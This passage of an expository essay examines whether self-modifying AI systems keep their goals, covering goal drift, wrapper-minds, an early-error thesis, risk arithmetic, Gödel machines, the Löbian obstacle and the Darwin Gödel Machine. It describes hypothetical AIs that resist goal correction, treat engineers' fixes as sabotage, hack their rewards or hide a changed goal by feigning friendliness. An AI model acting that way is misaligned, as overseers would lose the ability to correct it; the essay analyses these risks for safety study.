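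In the worst case, nothing in the new model corresponds to the goal. Tegmark imagines a system that must maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It encourages compassion and church attendance, then discovers that there are no souls. If it is completely sure of this, every plan scores zero on that goal, and any minor goal it also has will determine everything it does. For example, a system that gave 99.9% of its weight to souls and 0.1% to tidy churches would now act only to keep churches tidy.

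Tegmark concludes that the only programmable goals guaranteed to stay well defined are those about physical quantities such as energy or entropy, and that there is no reason to think any of these would ensure humanity's survival. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly observes that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, which are in a sense less real than atoms. But this also suggests that a system could resolve many crises by keeping its old model alongside the new one and still using the old one to define its goal. In the same way, people who learn that a table is mostly empty space go on using tables, because the everyday model still describes the world well enough. Keeping the old model would not work for a goal about souls, because in that case the old model was wrong.

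### New motives that nobody chose

A system may also acquire new motives just by learning. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, a 2018 book chapter, distinguish four kinds of goal change. Either the system's motives or its picture of the world can change, and the change can come from ordinary learning or from deliberate editing:

| | Through learning | Through deliberate editing |
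|---|---|---|
| Motives | Motivation drift: a person learns to like mushrooms | Motivation hacking: an agent alters its reward system so that it is always satisfied |
| Picture of the world | Representation drift: a person decides that cows count as pets and should be protected | Representation hacking: an agent that values rabbits simulates them instead of looking after real ones |

People's motivations drift because things that reliably predict a reward become rewarding themselves. Someone who pursues money for what it buys may come to want money for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a person who has driven to the same grocery shop a hundred times and feels a twinge of sadness at never making the drive again. In Pei Wang's account, a system drifts because it has lost track of why it adopted a goal, but a person whose motivations drift in this way may still remember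 the original reason.

Designers could prevent this by hardwiring the goal and making the system work out each time which actions would achieve it. According to Herd and colleagues, that would make the system more vulnerable to representation drift, since its actions would then all depend on how it interprets one fixed goal. A system told to make people happy might start out benevolent and later decide that forcing heroin on them satisfies the goal better.

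People seem to have some protection against this because what they do to serve one goal can become a goal in itself. Herd and colleagues use this to explain why a Christian who loses his faith often goes on helping the poor. Tegmark's soul-saving system might benefit in the same way. With a hardwired goal it would have nothing left to do, but if it had also come to value compassion, it could go on encouraging compassion.

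However, flexible motives may also make deliberate hacking more likely. Herd and colleagues imagine a device that would keep its user in ecstasy except when they had to meet their physical needs. Someone who judged the device by their current goals, like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, would refuse it, while someone who added up future rewards, much like the hedonistic agent, would accept.

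Herd and colleagues are not fully convinced that judging by current goals would prevent hacking in a real system. They also expect that doing so everywhere would take far more computation than relying on a learned sense of what has been rewarding, because the system would have to predict the results of every action and every line of thought. They suggest a compromise in which the system uses its learned sense to choose what to think about and makes full predictions before it acts, for instance before it edits its own motives. The system would also need goals that a simulation, such as a simulated rabbit, can't satisfy.

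They conclude that each remedy makes some other kind of goal change more likely. They argue largely by analogy with people, so the conclusion needs testing on AI systems, but it is a reason to doubt that a single design choice will make a learning system's goals stable.

### Would an advanced system have a fixed goal at all?

nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, questions the assumption behind much of this debate. The pseudonymous author uses "wrapper-mind" for a system whose reasoning all serves one fixed goal that the reasoning itself can't revise. People are the only known beings with human-level intelligence, and they are not like this. As far as anyone can tell, most machine-learning models are not either. Their abilities look more like general tools that could serve many different goals.

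In nostalgebraist's example, a child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of a type of magnetic material at thirty, as her values mature with her understanding. A wrapper-mind would keep pursuing the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship forever, even if it knew the idea was naive. Nostalgebraist argues that values must be revisable, as beliefs are, to be about anything in the world. This fits de Blanc's examples, in which an agent could not have acted on its goal without reinterpreting it.

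The usual reply is that conflict creates pressure towards a consistent goal. Suppose a system wants only paperclips on odd days and only staples on even days. Its factory can make 1,000 items a day, but refitting it each night reduces that to 700, so it averages 350 paperclips and 350 staples a day. If it permanently divided the factory in two, it could make 500 of each a day. The system prefers this arrangement on both odd and even days, so it has a reason to adopt it even though it never aimed to have stable goals.

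But this does not tell us which goal the system will end up with. On an odd day, it would like permanent paperclip production even better, at 1,000 a day. If it gains the ability to make irreversible changes to itself on an odd day, it has no need to compromise and will give up making staples because of the date.

In the discussion of the essay, Vladimir Nesov gives the standard reasons to expect that systems without fixed goals would eventually acquire them or build other systems that have them. On this view, the first dangerous systems would probably not be wrapper-minds, but their successors would be. Alex Turner asks why consistent decisions should require a wrapper-mind, and says nobody has observed a single, always-active goal emerging in this way. Quintin Pope thinks the consistent version of a person would balance all of her values instead of reducing them to something narrow.

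The post *in defense of wrapper minds* argues that training pushes in this direction. An agent that learns to find cheese in a maze may be heading for something that usually appears near the cheese. If the mazes vary enough, that habit will sometimes fail, as will any other fixed set of habits. Training will then favour an agent that can work out how to reach cheese in unfamiliar mazes and isn't distracted by anything else. The post concedes that the process may stop halfway, as it did with humans, or produce an agent that aims at something slightly different.

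Critics in the comments reply that good performance can't show what an agent cares about. An agent that wants something else, but understands what the training rewards, could find the cheese just as reliably. They also point out that an agent could use a general planning ability to serve many different motives, without any one goal directing everything. These objections seem strong enough that we shouldn't assume training will produce a wrapper-mind, though the pressure towards consistency could still be real.

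Having no fixed goal would not make a system safe, either. Donald Hobson, another commenter on nostalgebraist's essay, imagines a paperclip maximiser that switches to making staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat. Its goal can change, but nobody could reason with it about ethics.

### Which changes the earlier system would endorse

One way to tell an improvement from a mistake is to ask whether the earlier system would have approved the change if it had fully understood the effects. The agent in de Blanc's corridor would presumably approve of standing at the real right end. The system with the odd and even days would approve, on any day, of dividing its factory if the only alternative was constant refitting. It would approve of permanent paperclip production only if asked on an odd day, so the answer for a mixed system can depend on when it is asked.

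Deleting curiosity passes the test if the system valued discoveries only as a means to something else. If it also valued them for their own sake, the deletion is a loss by its own standards. Most motivation drift fails the test, since a system that wants only paperclips gains nothing from becoming fond of its steel supplier. The Christian may be an exception, because while he still believed, he might well have hoped to go on helping the poor if he ever lost his faith. Motivation hacking passes for an agent that maximizes the sum of its future rewards, even if its developers strongly object.

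The test is inconclusive when a concept splits. A system that had never distinguished a paperclip's shape from its grip had no preference about how to weigh them, though it might have had a preferred way to decide, such as asking its designers. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes an agent design based on a similar idea. A realistic agent would want to stop learning, so the design has the agent learn the procedure for updating its utility function and calculate value with that procedure. The agent would then endorse whatever revisions the procedure produced, and would have reason to resist only changes that interfered with the procedure.

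A real system would have to apply the test without fully understanding the change or its own drives. It might wrongly believe that it values curiosity only as a means, and delete its drive to be curious. It would be unlikely to correct this mistake, because it would no longer have the drive that made the loss matter.

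## Why errors in early self-modifications may be the greater danger

A system that has deleted its curiosity by mistake no longer wants what it has lost. The early-error thesis extends this point to the final goal:

1. A system protects its goal from a change only if it predicts correctly what the change will do to that goal.
2. Early in its development, a system makes such predictions badly.
3. It will therefore sometimes make a change that it would have rejected if it had understood the effects, and its successor will have a different goal.
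4. The successor judges later changes by its own goal, so it has no reason to restore the old one and some reason to stop anyone else from doing so.
5. Each further improvement makes the successor better at pursuing the altered goal and at protecting it.

Anyone who accepts the usual argument for goal preservation will find most of this thesis hard to reject. It only adds that a system may already have the wrong goal by the time it becomes good at protecting one. It is less clear how often a weak system would give itself the wrong goal by mistake, and whether people would catch the error in time.

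### How a weak system overlooks a change to its goal

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) argues that most utility functions should be stable, "provided that the AI can correctly project the result of its own self-modifications". It uses the analogy of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill because he abhors killing. His horror of killing would not protect him if someone dissolved the pill in his tea, because he would not know he was taking it.

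Self-modification leaves less room for error than ordinary action. When a tactic fails, a system can update its picture of the world and try another. But a self-improving system might have to make a million successive changes to its code without a catastrophe. If each change carried the same independent risk, keeping the total risk of catastrophe to 1% would require a risk of about one in a hundred million per change.

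In 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that to recognise a mistake before making it, a system needs the relevant knowledge, enough computing power to work out the consequences, and some way to tell which actions need checking. He imagined a system about to drop a refrigerator from a third-storey window. It might know all about gravity and human bodies, but if it gave the decision as little thought as opening a bottle of Coke, it would not notice that someone could be standing below. People recognise at a glance that dropping a refrigerator needs more care, and he thought an AI could easily be much worse at this.

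The paperclip maker could miss the flaw in its new detection routine because it had not learned that foil can have the outline of a paperclip. It might also be unable to predict how the factory would use the routine after several more upgrades, or it might evaluate the change only for speed, without checking how it affects the goal.

A system can also make a large change without deciding to. Yudkowsky called this "autonomic blindness". A system that would carefully examine a plan to alter a gigabyte of its memory might make the same alteration through many tiny decisions, each too small to prompt a check. He expected developers to solve this problem almost automatically before any AI could harm a person, but he did not think it safe to assume they would.

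### Why the mistake lasts

Self-improving systems should be good at correcting many other mistakes. Suppose programmers replace a system's fast sorting routine with a slow one and delete its memory of the fast one. Yudkowsky expected the system to reinvent a fast routine eventually, because sorting quickly serves its goals. He also thought an ordinary mistake would make the next one less likely, since the system would find the cause and fix it.

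A system does not repair an altered goal in this way. The successor that counts foil outlines would replace a slow sorting routine, but it would have no reason to replace its detector. Omohundro (2008) expects almost all self-improving systems to protect both their utility function and the means by which they measure utility. This successor measures utility with its outline detector, so it would treat an engineer's attempt to reinstall the old detection routine as sabotage.

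Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose programmer tells it to love its mummy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer, who protests and asks it to revise its goal. It refuses because a revision would make the copies less likely. An AI with more social understanding might not reveal the disagreement. Yudkowsky expected a mature AI whose goals had changed to recognize that it was now at odds with its programmers and pretend to be friendly until it became superintelligent.

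His "Nightmare Scenario" combines these problems. In it, an infant self-modifying AI makes an innocent error that wrecks its goal system, and the programmers do not notice. The AI is not yet intelligent enough to find such mistakes in its own code, but it is intelligent enough to hide the result. If he is right, the most dangerous error need not be the first one. A system that can't yet hide anything may make worse mistakes, but people have a better chance of noticing them.

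### When a system misjudges a change

A simple model shows what it means to misjudge a change. Suppose a change would multiply what the system can achieve by G, but has a probability p of losing the goal. If the goal is lost, the successor produces nothing of value by the old standard. Counting what the system would achieve without the change as 1, the change is worth

G × (1 − p)

The system should make the change if this is more than 1, which means that

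p < 1 − 1/G

For a change that doubles capability, the threshold is 50%. For one that multiplies it by ten, it is 90%.

The system doesn't know p and has to estimate it. It misjudges the change if the estimate and the true value fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose G is 10 and the system estimates the risk at 5% when it is really 95%. It expects the change to multiply its achievements by 9.5, but the true expected multiplier is 0.5, half of what it would have achieved by leaving itself alone.

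A system can lose its goal without misjudging the risk. Even if it correctly estimated an 80% chance of losing its goal, it would still accept that risk for a tenfold improvement. After ten such gambles in a row, its expected achievement would be about a thousand times greater, but the chance that it still had its goal would be about one in ten million.

A system that overestimates the risk of modifying itself also makes a mistake, but it can usually reconsider later. If it underestimates the risk and loses its goal, its successor will see no reason to reconsider. So even if its estimates are too high as often as they are too low, the losses do not cancel out.

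Choosing the best-looking changes makes this worse, because a system that compares many possible changes will tend to pick those whose benefits it has overestimated or whose dangers it has missed. The outline detector was attractive for its speed, which may have come from skipping the test of whether the object would hold paper together.

Early changes may also offer larger gains. Yudkowsky and colleagues note that an AI could face diminishing returns as it makes the easiest improvements first. If early changes multiply capability by 10 and later ones by only 1.1, the threshold for acceptable risk falls from 90% to about 9%. Even a system that always estimated the risk correctly would then accept much greater risks at the start. But a much smaller error could lead a system to accept a late change it should reject, such as estimating the risk at 5% when it is really 12%.

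### When the early steps carry most of the risk

Whether early changes are the main danger depends on how quickly the risk falls. Nobody has measured these risks for a self-improving system, so the following numbers are only illustrations.

If every change has a 1% chance of losing the goal, the chance of at least one loss in 100 changes is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

In this case, early changes are no riskier than later ones. The first ten together carry a risk of slightly under 10%, and so does any later run of ten if the goal has survived until then.

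Suppose that the first change has a 5% risk and that the risk shrinks by a fifth at each step, to 4%, 3.2%, 2.56% and so on. The risks add up to 25%, and the chance of at least one loss is about 22%, however long the process continues. Two thirds of the summed risk falls in the first five steps. If developers could make those five steps completely safe, the total chance of a loss would drop to about 8%.

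If the risk falls more slowly, the cumulative risk never levels off. Suppose the risk is 5% at the first step, half of that at the second, a third of that at the third, and so on. The chance of at least one loss is then about 23% after 100 steps, 39% after 10,000 and 51% after a million. The first step is still the riskiest, but most of the risk over a million steps comes after the first hundred.

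People usually expect the risk to fall because they expect more intelligent systems to make fewer mistakes. Yudkowsky thought this would happen in the long run, and that a superintelligent AI would avoid the blatant errors found in many disaster scenarios.

A more speculative reason to worry about early errors applies to a system whose goal includes an instruction to improve that goal while keeping to its spirit. Each version gives the next a slightly different goal, and these small changes could add up to a goal unlike the original. But the changes might also get smaller over time, so that the system approaches a goal that its own instruction would leave unchanged.

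Suppose one could measure the distance between two goals, and a system's first revision moved its goal by 8 units, the next by 4, then 2, then 1, halving each time. The goal would move 16 units in all, 15 of them in the first four revisions. Later versions would preserve their goals almost perfectly, but those goals could still be very different from the original. Real systems have not been proven to converge like this, and the result depends on how one measures the distance between goals. Still, the example shows that a long record of stability among advanced versions would not be evidence that the original goal had survived.

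There is also good reason to doubt that the risk will fall, because successors become harder to judge even as systems get better at judging them. If each successor is ten times as capable as its designer, the designer is always judging something far more capable than itself. It may be unable to follow the successor's reasoning, and a successor with the wrong goal might behave well only while the designer tests it. The risk at each step could then stay constant or even rise.

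The early-error thesis therefore holds only if a system's ability to judge changes grows faster than the difficulty of judging them. This seems plausible for a system that edits one small routine at a time, because a better programmer should find more flaws in a routine of a given length. It is much less obvious for a system that trains an entire replacement for itself.

### What a nearly perfect agent can lose

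The perfect optimiser in Everitt and colleagues' model loses nothing by rewriting itself. Tětek and colleagues use the same model to study agents with small imperfections. They consider four kinds, with the number ε setting the size of the error in the first three:

- An ε-optimiser may choose an action worth up to ε less than the best one, counting everything that follows from the choice.
- An ε-misaligned agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function may differ from the correct one by up to ε at each step.
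- An ε-ignorant agent optimises perfectly with inaccurate beliefs. The probability it gives to any event at the next step may be wrong by up to ε.
- An impatient agent optimises perfectly, but it discounts the future more heavily than it should.

They then ask how much expected utility the agent might lose from some later step t onwards, treating that step as the present. For the ε-optimiser, they prove that the loss is at most the smaller of two numbers:

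ε / γ^(t−1) and 1 / (1 − γ)

As before, γ is the discount factor. The second number is the highest total utility the agent could possibly achieve, so it can't lose more than that. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible total is 100, and the limit on the loss grows like this:

| Step t | Largest possible expected loss from that step onwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.2 |
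| 500 | 1.5 |
| 700 | 11 |
| 900 | 84 |
| 918 and later | 100 |

The limit doubles about every 69 steps and reaches 100 after about 917, so an agent that starts within 0.01 of perfection could end up worthless.

To prove the formula, suppose the version of the agent in charge at step t will lose an average of δ from then on. Discounting makes that loss worth only γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1. The original agent was within ε of the best possible result, so γ^(t−1) × δ ≤ ε. Dividing both sides by γ^(t−1) gives the formula. For instance, a loss of 11 at step 700 is worth only about 0.01 at step 1, so an ε-optimiser might let it happen. If ε is zero, the agent can't lose anything, which is the earlier result for perfect agents.

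Tětek and colleagues describe an agent that comes very close to the formula's limit, which shows that the formula is not just overcautious. The agent has two actions, one scoring 1 and the other 0, and each version selects a new successor. With the numbers above, the first 917 versions take the good action and every later version takes the bad one. The original agent still counts as nearly optimal because the bad actions start so far in the future.

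This agent behaves perfectly until it collapses, so an engineer who tested it at each of the first 900 steps would see nothing wrong. The loss in the formula grows because the collapse is getting closer, not because the agent's behaviour is gradually worsening.

The limit also applies only to the average over all possible outcomes, so an unlucky agent could do much worse much sooner. Suppose an agent selects a successor that will behave badly forever if it observes a certain event at the first step, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. If the event occurs, the agent loses 99 of a possible 100. But the expected loss is only 0.0099, so the choice is still within 0.01 of the best.

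A fixed program could also behave well for 917 steps and then badly. Tětek and colleagues compare the self-modifying agent with one whose choices stay within ε of the best in every situation it encounters. The second agent never loses more than 0.01, counting from any step. Self-modification is dangerous in their model because the agent can replace a reliable way of making decisions with an unreliable one.

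### Errors of knowledge

The other three kinds of agent lose no more in the worst case with self-modification than without it. Each optimises perfectly by its own mistaken standard, so it never selects a successor that is worse by that standard. The error therefore does not grow, though it may be very large from the start.

The ε-misaligned agent can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 2 out of 100 with the same numbers. An error of 0.01 at each step can change the estimated value of a plan by up to 1. The agent might therefore overrate a bad plan by 1 and underrate a good one by 1, and so choose the bad plan even though it is worth 2 less.

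Wrong beliefs can do far more damage. The limit for the ε-ignorant agent is

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

or about 99.5 out of 100. The reason is that small errors in prediction accumulate over a long plan. In an example from the proof, the agent scores 1 at every step until a permanent failure occurs, and 0 after that. One action is completely safe, while the other has a 2% chance of causing the failure each time the agent takes it. The agent believes that both have a 1% chance, so it may well choose the dangerous one every time. It then gets only about a third of the utility that it could have had.

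An impatient agent can also lose most of what matters. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.999, which makes the highest possible total 1,000, but the agent uses 0.99. To this agent, the first 69 steps are worth as much as all the later ones combined. It might therefore choose a perfect score for 69 steps and nothing afterwards over nothing for 69 steps and a perfect score afterwards. Under the correct discount factor, that choice loses about 867.

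Errors of knowledge can still cause harm, even though Tětek and colleagues find that self-modification is less dangerous for agents with these errors than for ε-optimisers. They also show that when an agent has several imperfections at once, the limits on the separate losses add up, and only the part due to imperfect optimisation grows over time.

### What the theorem implies for early errors

In this model, the paperclip maker most resembles an ε-optimiser, because it selected a successor that was worse than it could have chosen. Its mistake about its detector doesn't make it ε-ignorant, because an ε-ignorant agent is wrong only about what it will observe, and the paperclip maker was wrong about what it was installing. Of the kinds of imperfection in the model, only ε-optimisation has a worst case that grows through self-modification.

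The theorem therefore supports part of the early-error thesis. An error that lowers value by almost nothing, as measured at the first step, can allow a total loss later, and the agent has no reason to give up more value than that to prevent it. But the theorem does not show that early changes are more likely to go wrong than later ones, and the agent in the model does not become more capable over time.

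The result also depends heavily on discounting. Measured from the first step, the loss never exceeds 0.01, so someone who discounted the future as the agent does would have little to worry about. The problem arises if designers care about what happens at step 918 but make the agent discount because planning far ahead is too difficult. With heavier discounting, the possible disaster comes sooner. With γ = 0.9, the limit doubles about every 6.6 steps, and the agent could be worthless after about 67. With γ = 0.999, this would take about 11,500 steps.

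Tětek and colleagues also assume that no human corrects the agent. They study the worst case because they want to know whether anyone could guarantee good behaviour. They don't claim that every such agent will do as badly as the theorem allows.

They do consider random errors of knowledge, which are less extreme than the worst case. In suitable environments, the expected loss with the same numbers is about 0.5 for errors in the utility function and about 11 for errors in belief. But they have no similar result for imperfect optimisation, so it is unclear whether a typical ε-optimiser would deteriorate at all. They suspect that many realistic models would also deteriorate exponentially in the long run, but say this needs further checking.

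### Could a weak system see the danger?

One objection to the early-error thesis is that even a system with very little intelligence could work out that changing its goal would be bad by the standards of its present goal, and try to prevent the change.

A system may know that changing its goal would be bad without knowing which modifications would change it. For example, a system built to maximise paperclips could keep that instruction but alter its goal by rewriting the routine that decides what counts as a paperclip.

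The objection suggests a simple precaution. A system that can't judge changes to its detector could leave the detector unchanged, which would avoid this particular mistake. But the detector's output also depends on other parts of the system. Suppose the system saves memory by compressing its camera images more heavily, which removes the fine detail that distinguished wire from foil. The unchanged detector now counts both. In a neural network, there may be no separate detector to leave unchanged.

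Even a weak system might therefore try to protect its goal and avoid the most obvious mistakes. It would still make mistakes it can't detect, and these are the ones that matter to the argument that early errors may be the greater danger.

### Correcting the system while it is weak

A more serious objection is that early errors need not be permanent, because people can correct a weak system. If an early version of the paperclip maker begins to stamp outlines out of foil, someone in the factory will probably notice, and the machine won't be able to stop them from restoring the previous version.

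Yudkowsky relied on this kind of correction. He thought young AIs would probably be less trustworthy than people, and that an AI without a bias in its own favour would agree. If it would accept the programmers' doubts about another new and untested AI, it should accept the same doubts about itself. He found it hard to imagine a catastrophic error that a young AI would spot but its programmers would ignore, unless the programmers were malicious or treated the AI as an adversary. A mature AI that still wanted to be friendly could then correct any smaller errors the programmers had made.

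He also expected programmers to have plenty of warning, seeing about a hundred innocent mistakes before one that affected the AI's friendliness, and several dozen obvious disasters of that kind before one that nobody noticed. If they had never seen an ordinary mistake destroy the goal, they could be fairly confident that it had not happened unseen.

This reasoning works if most errors that destroy the goal are easy to see. If only one in 50 escapes notice, the first such error has a 2% chance of being hidden. But programmers fix the kinds of error they can see, so hidden kinds make up a growing share of those that remain. The outline detector, for example, had passed every test the system gave it. People might also have no time to look closely at most changes if a system makes thousands a day.

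Correction also becomes harder as the system becomes more capable. The following made-up numbers show how this could affect the overall risk:

| Stage | Chance of losing the goal | Chance that people fail to correct it | Chance of a lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| System able to hide a changed goal | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| System very good at predicting its own changes | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

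The weak system is the most likely to lose its goal, but the middle-stage system is the most likely to lose it permanently. As in the Nightmare Scenario, the middle-stage system can already hide an error but can't yet find it. If these numbers were roughly right, developers who took great care over the first few changes and then relaxed would be doing so when permanent loss was most likely.

### Later errors and higher stakes

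Later errors may also do more harm. A system that controls one machine wastes some foil if it starts making foil outlines, but a system that controls much of the world's industry could cause a catastrophe by doing the same. A small chance of a later error might therefore matter more than a large chance of an early one.

An early error that nobody corrects can lead to the same catastrophe as a late one. Suppose one system loses its goal at the 3rd change and another at the 90th, and both go on to control much of the world's industry. Both will then use that power to make foil outlines. The early error is less dangerous only because people have longer to find and reverse it, so the danger depends mostly on whether they would.

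An early error may also spread further, because every later version descends from the system in which it occurred and may inherit it. If an error occurs later, there may be other copies of the system that still have the original goal and could notice the change and oppose it. This safeguard would fail if all the copies installed the same faulty update, or if the altered copy quickly overpowered the others.

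Early errors are most likely to be the greater danger when a system's judgement improves quickly and people are unlikely to catch its first serious mistake. Later changes could easily be more dangerous if people can reliably correct a weak system, or if each successor is as hard to judge as the last.

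## How a system could check a change before making it

The danger of self-modification, at any stage, depends on how well a system can predict what a change will do. The paperclip maker tested its new detection routine on ten thousand old images, which was not enough. It could have required a proof that the routine was an improvement, run better tests, or followed a rule limiting the changes it could accept. Researchers have worked on all three approaches, and each requires something different from a weak early system.

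### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Kurt Gödel's work on self-referential statements inspired the design and its name.

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software, the environment, the cost of each computation and the utility function. A rewrite happens like this:

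1. The searcher generates a candidate rewriting program and tries to build a proof about it. Each line of the proof must be an axiom, an observation of the machine's own memory, or a consequence of earlier lines.
2. It looks for a "target theorem", which states that running the candidate at a given moment has higher expected utility than leaving the software alone and continuing to search.
3. When it finds one, the machine checks that there is still time to switch at that moment.
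4. If there is, it waits for the moment and hands control to the rewriting program, which may replace all the software, including the proof searcher.

The machine rewrites itself only if doing so now has higher expected utility than continuing to search, which includes the chance to adopt any better rewrite it finds later. Expected utility also covers everything the changed machine will go on to do, so the first rewrite must be good even after accounting for all the rewrites it leads to. The machine may replace its utility function too, but only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. This is the usual argument for goal preservation, except that it relies on proof instead of prediction.

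If the machine can't find a proof, it stays as it is. A weak Gödel machine would therefore miss most improvements, which is much safer than making bad changes. Ten thousand matching images would not have been enough for it to install the outline detector, since they don't prove that the two routines always agree.

However, even a valid proof can have a false conclusion if one of its axioms is false. Suppose the designers include the axiom that anything in the factory with the outline of a paperclip is a paperclip, which has always been true so far. The machine can now prove that the outline detector gives the right answers faster, so it installs the detector and later counts paperclip-shaped pieces of foil as paperclips.

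### Why nobody has built a full Gödel machine

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber wrote that no practical implementations existed yet and that they would probably need a careful choice of axioms and proof searcher. Nobody has built a full implementation since.

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A machine that only makes changes it can prove are improvements would therefore have to ignore some real improvements, even with unlimited computing power. A real machine must also find each proof within its limited time and memory.

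The search can take a very long time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out proof-writing programs and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. Suppose programs are built from 10 possible instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long. That program gets about one part in 10^20 of the running time. Even if it needs only 1,000 steps to write the proof, the whole search could take 10^23 steps, or about three million years at a billion steps a second. The machine can speed up its searcher, but only after finding a proof that doing so is useful.

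Small rewrites are usually easier to justify than total ones. To prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worthwhile, the machine only has to show which option has higher utility, without calculating the exact utility of either. A weak system might therefore be able to use proofs for narrow changes, such as replacing a routine with a faster one that always gives the same output. Proving anything comparable about a newly trained neural network would be far harder.

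### Löb's theorem and the tiling problem

A different problem arises when a successor will use proofs to make decisions. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) ask when an agent can approve a successor that reasons the same way it does. A property "tiles" if each version of an agent passes it on to the next, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

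Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule, and would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will act only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent can use the second line only if T itself can establish it. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem, named after the logician Martin Löb, is that

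if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ

This means that T can establish "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements that it already proves.

To see why, suppose T proves □φ → φ. Self-reference makes it possible to construct a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, and the two together give a proof of φ. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves □ψ → □φ. Combined with □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. T therefore proves ψ and, by the earlier argument, φ.

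Let φ be "1 = 2". If T could prove that any statement it proves is true, it could do so for φ, and would then prove that 1 = 2. So only an inconsistent theory could prove that every statement it proves is true.

The agent can therefore rely on its successor's proof that a new factory is safe only if the agent has already proved the same thing. It would have to check all of the successor's actions in advance, leaving the successor nothing to work out. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to use proofs to trust successors the Löbian obstacle.

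The agent could instead use a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. After a hundred changes, the agent reasons in T and can't approve another successor this way. Each version is also a weaker reasoner than the last, although self-improvement was meant to make it stronger.

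Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explore ways around this. In one, the agent reasons with an unspecified number of levels, κ, and trusts a successor at level κ − 1. Because κ never gets a definite value, the chain of successors has no definite last member. But the agent can then rely only on a weakened version of what its successor proves.

Designers could also impose the restriction from outside. A commenter on So8res's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* (2013) suggests that each agent act only on proofs of safety in T and build only successors with the same restrictions. The commenter acknowledges that no successor could then ever improve its basic logic. The agent also could not fully justify this rule to itself, so it would have to rely on its designers having got the rule right.

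### Approving a successor one can't predict

*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) defines its title term as reasoning about a successor whose actions one can't predict in detail. The term refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed the difficulty of writing characters more intelligent than their author. If a system could predict every action of a more intelligent successor, it would already be as intelligent as that successor. It therefore has to approve the successor for general reasons, much as a novice can be confident that a chess grandmaster will beat him without knowing which moves she will play.

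Everitt and colleagues' model omits this problem because its agent knows exactly which policy it is installing. Fallenstein and Soares think standard expected utility models have the same defect. They study formal proof because it offers a precise way to reason about a successor in general terms, although they doubt that real systems would base all their decisions on proofs.

Trusting its successors too much can be as bad for an agent as trusting them too little. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, but any day will do. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's version will act only if it has proved that the button eventually gets pressed. It trusts that proof and leaves the button alone. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it. This is called the "procrastination paradox". A satisfactory solution has to let an agent approve its successors while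 avoiding the paradox, and the solutions found so far are only partial.

The comparison with the grandmaster also leaves out an important difficulty. The novice expects to lose because he knows the grandmaster wants to win, but an earlier system still has to check what its successor's goal is. Evidence that the successor is very capable shows only that it will probably achieve its goal, whatever that goal is.

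Reasoning with probabilities may help. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason this way, though Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

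The research note *Tiling Without Omniscience* considers an agent that doesn't know exactly which action its later self will judge best. In this argument, the agent's error in predicting that action carries over without growing. If the error lowers utility by at most 0.01 units, then no self-modification can look more than 0.01 units better than staying the same. In Tětek and colleagues' model, by contrast, small errors grow. But the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, whichever modification it considers, and this isn't guaranteed. The error would presumably be largest in a weak system, which knows least about its own future choices.

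These results are about idealised reasoners, so a weak system could not use them directly to check a change. Designers might still use them to choose an architecture whose later versions would have reason to trust one another.

### Replacing proof with tests

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement of proof. It describes a coding agent made up of a language model and the code that gives the model tools and organises its work. The agent can rewrite this code but not the model's weights.

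The system keeps an archive of every working version. In each round it picks a version from the archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That version reads records of its own failed tasks, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The edited version then attempts a set of benchmark tasks. The system adds it to the archive if it works and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent, because a mediocre version sometimes leads to a much better one.

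After 80 rounds, the best version's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better tools for editing files and a procedure for comparing several possible solutions. The method works with present-day systems because it doesn't require proving anything about the changes.

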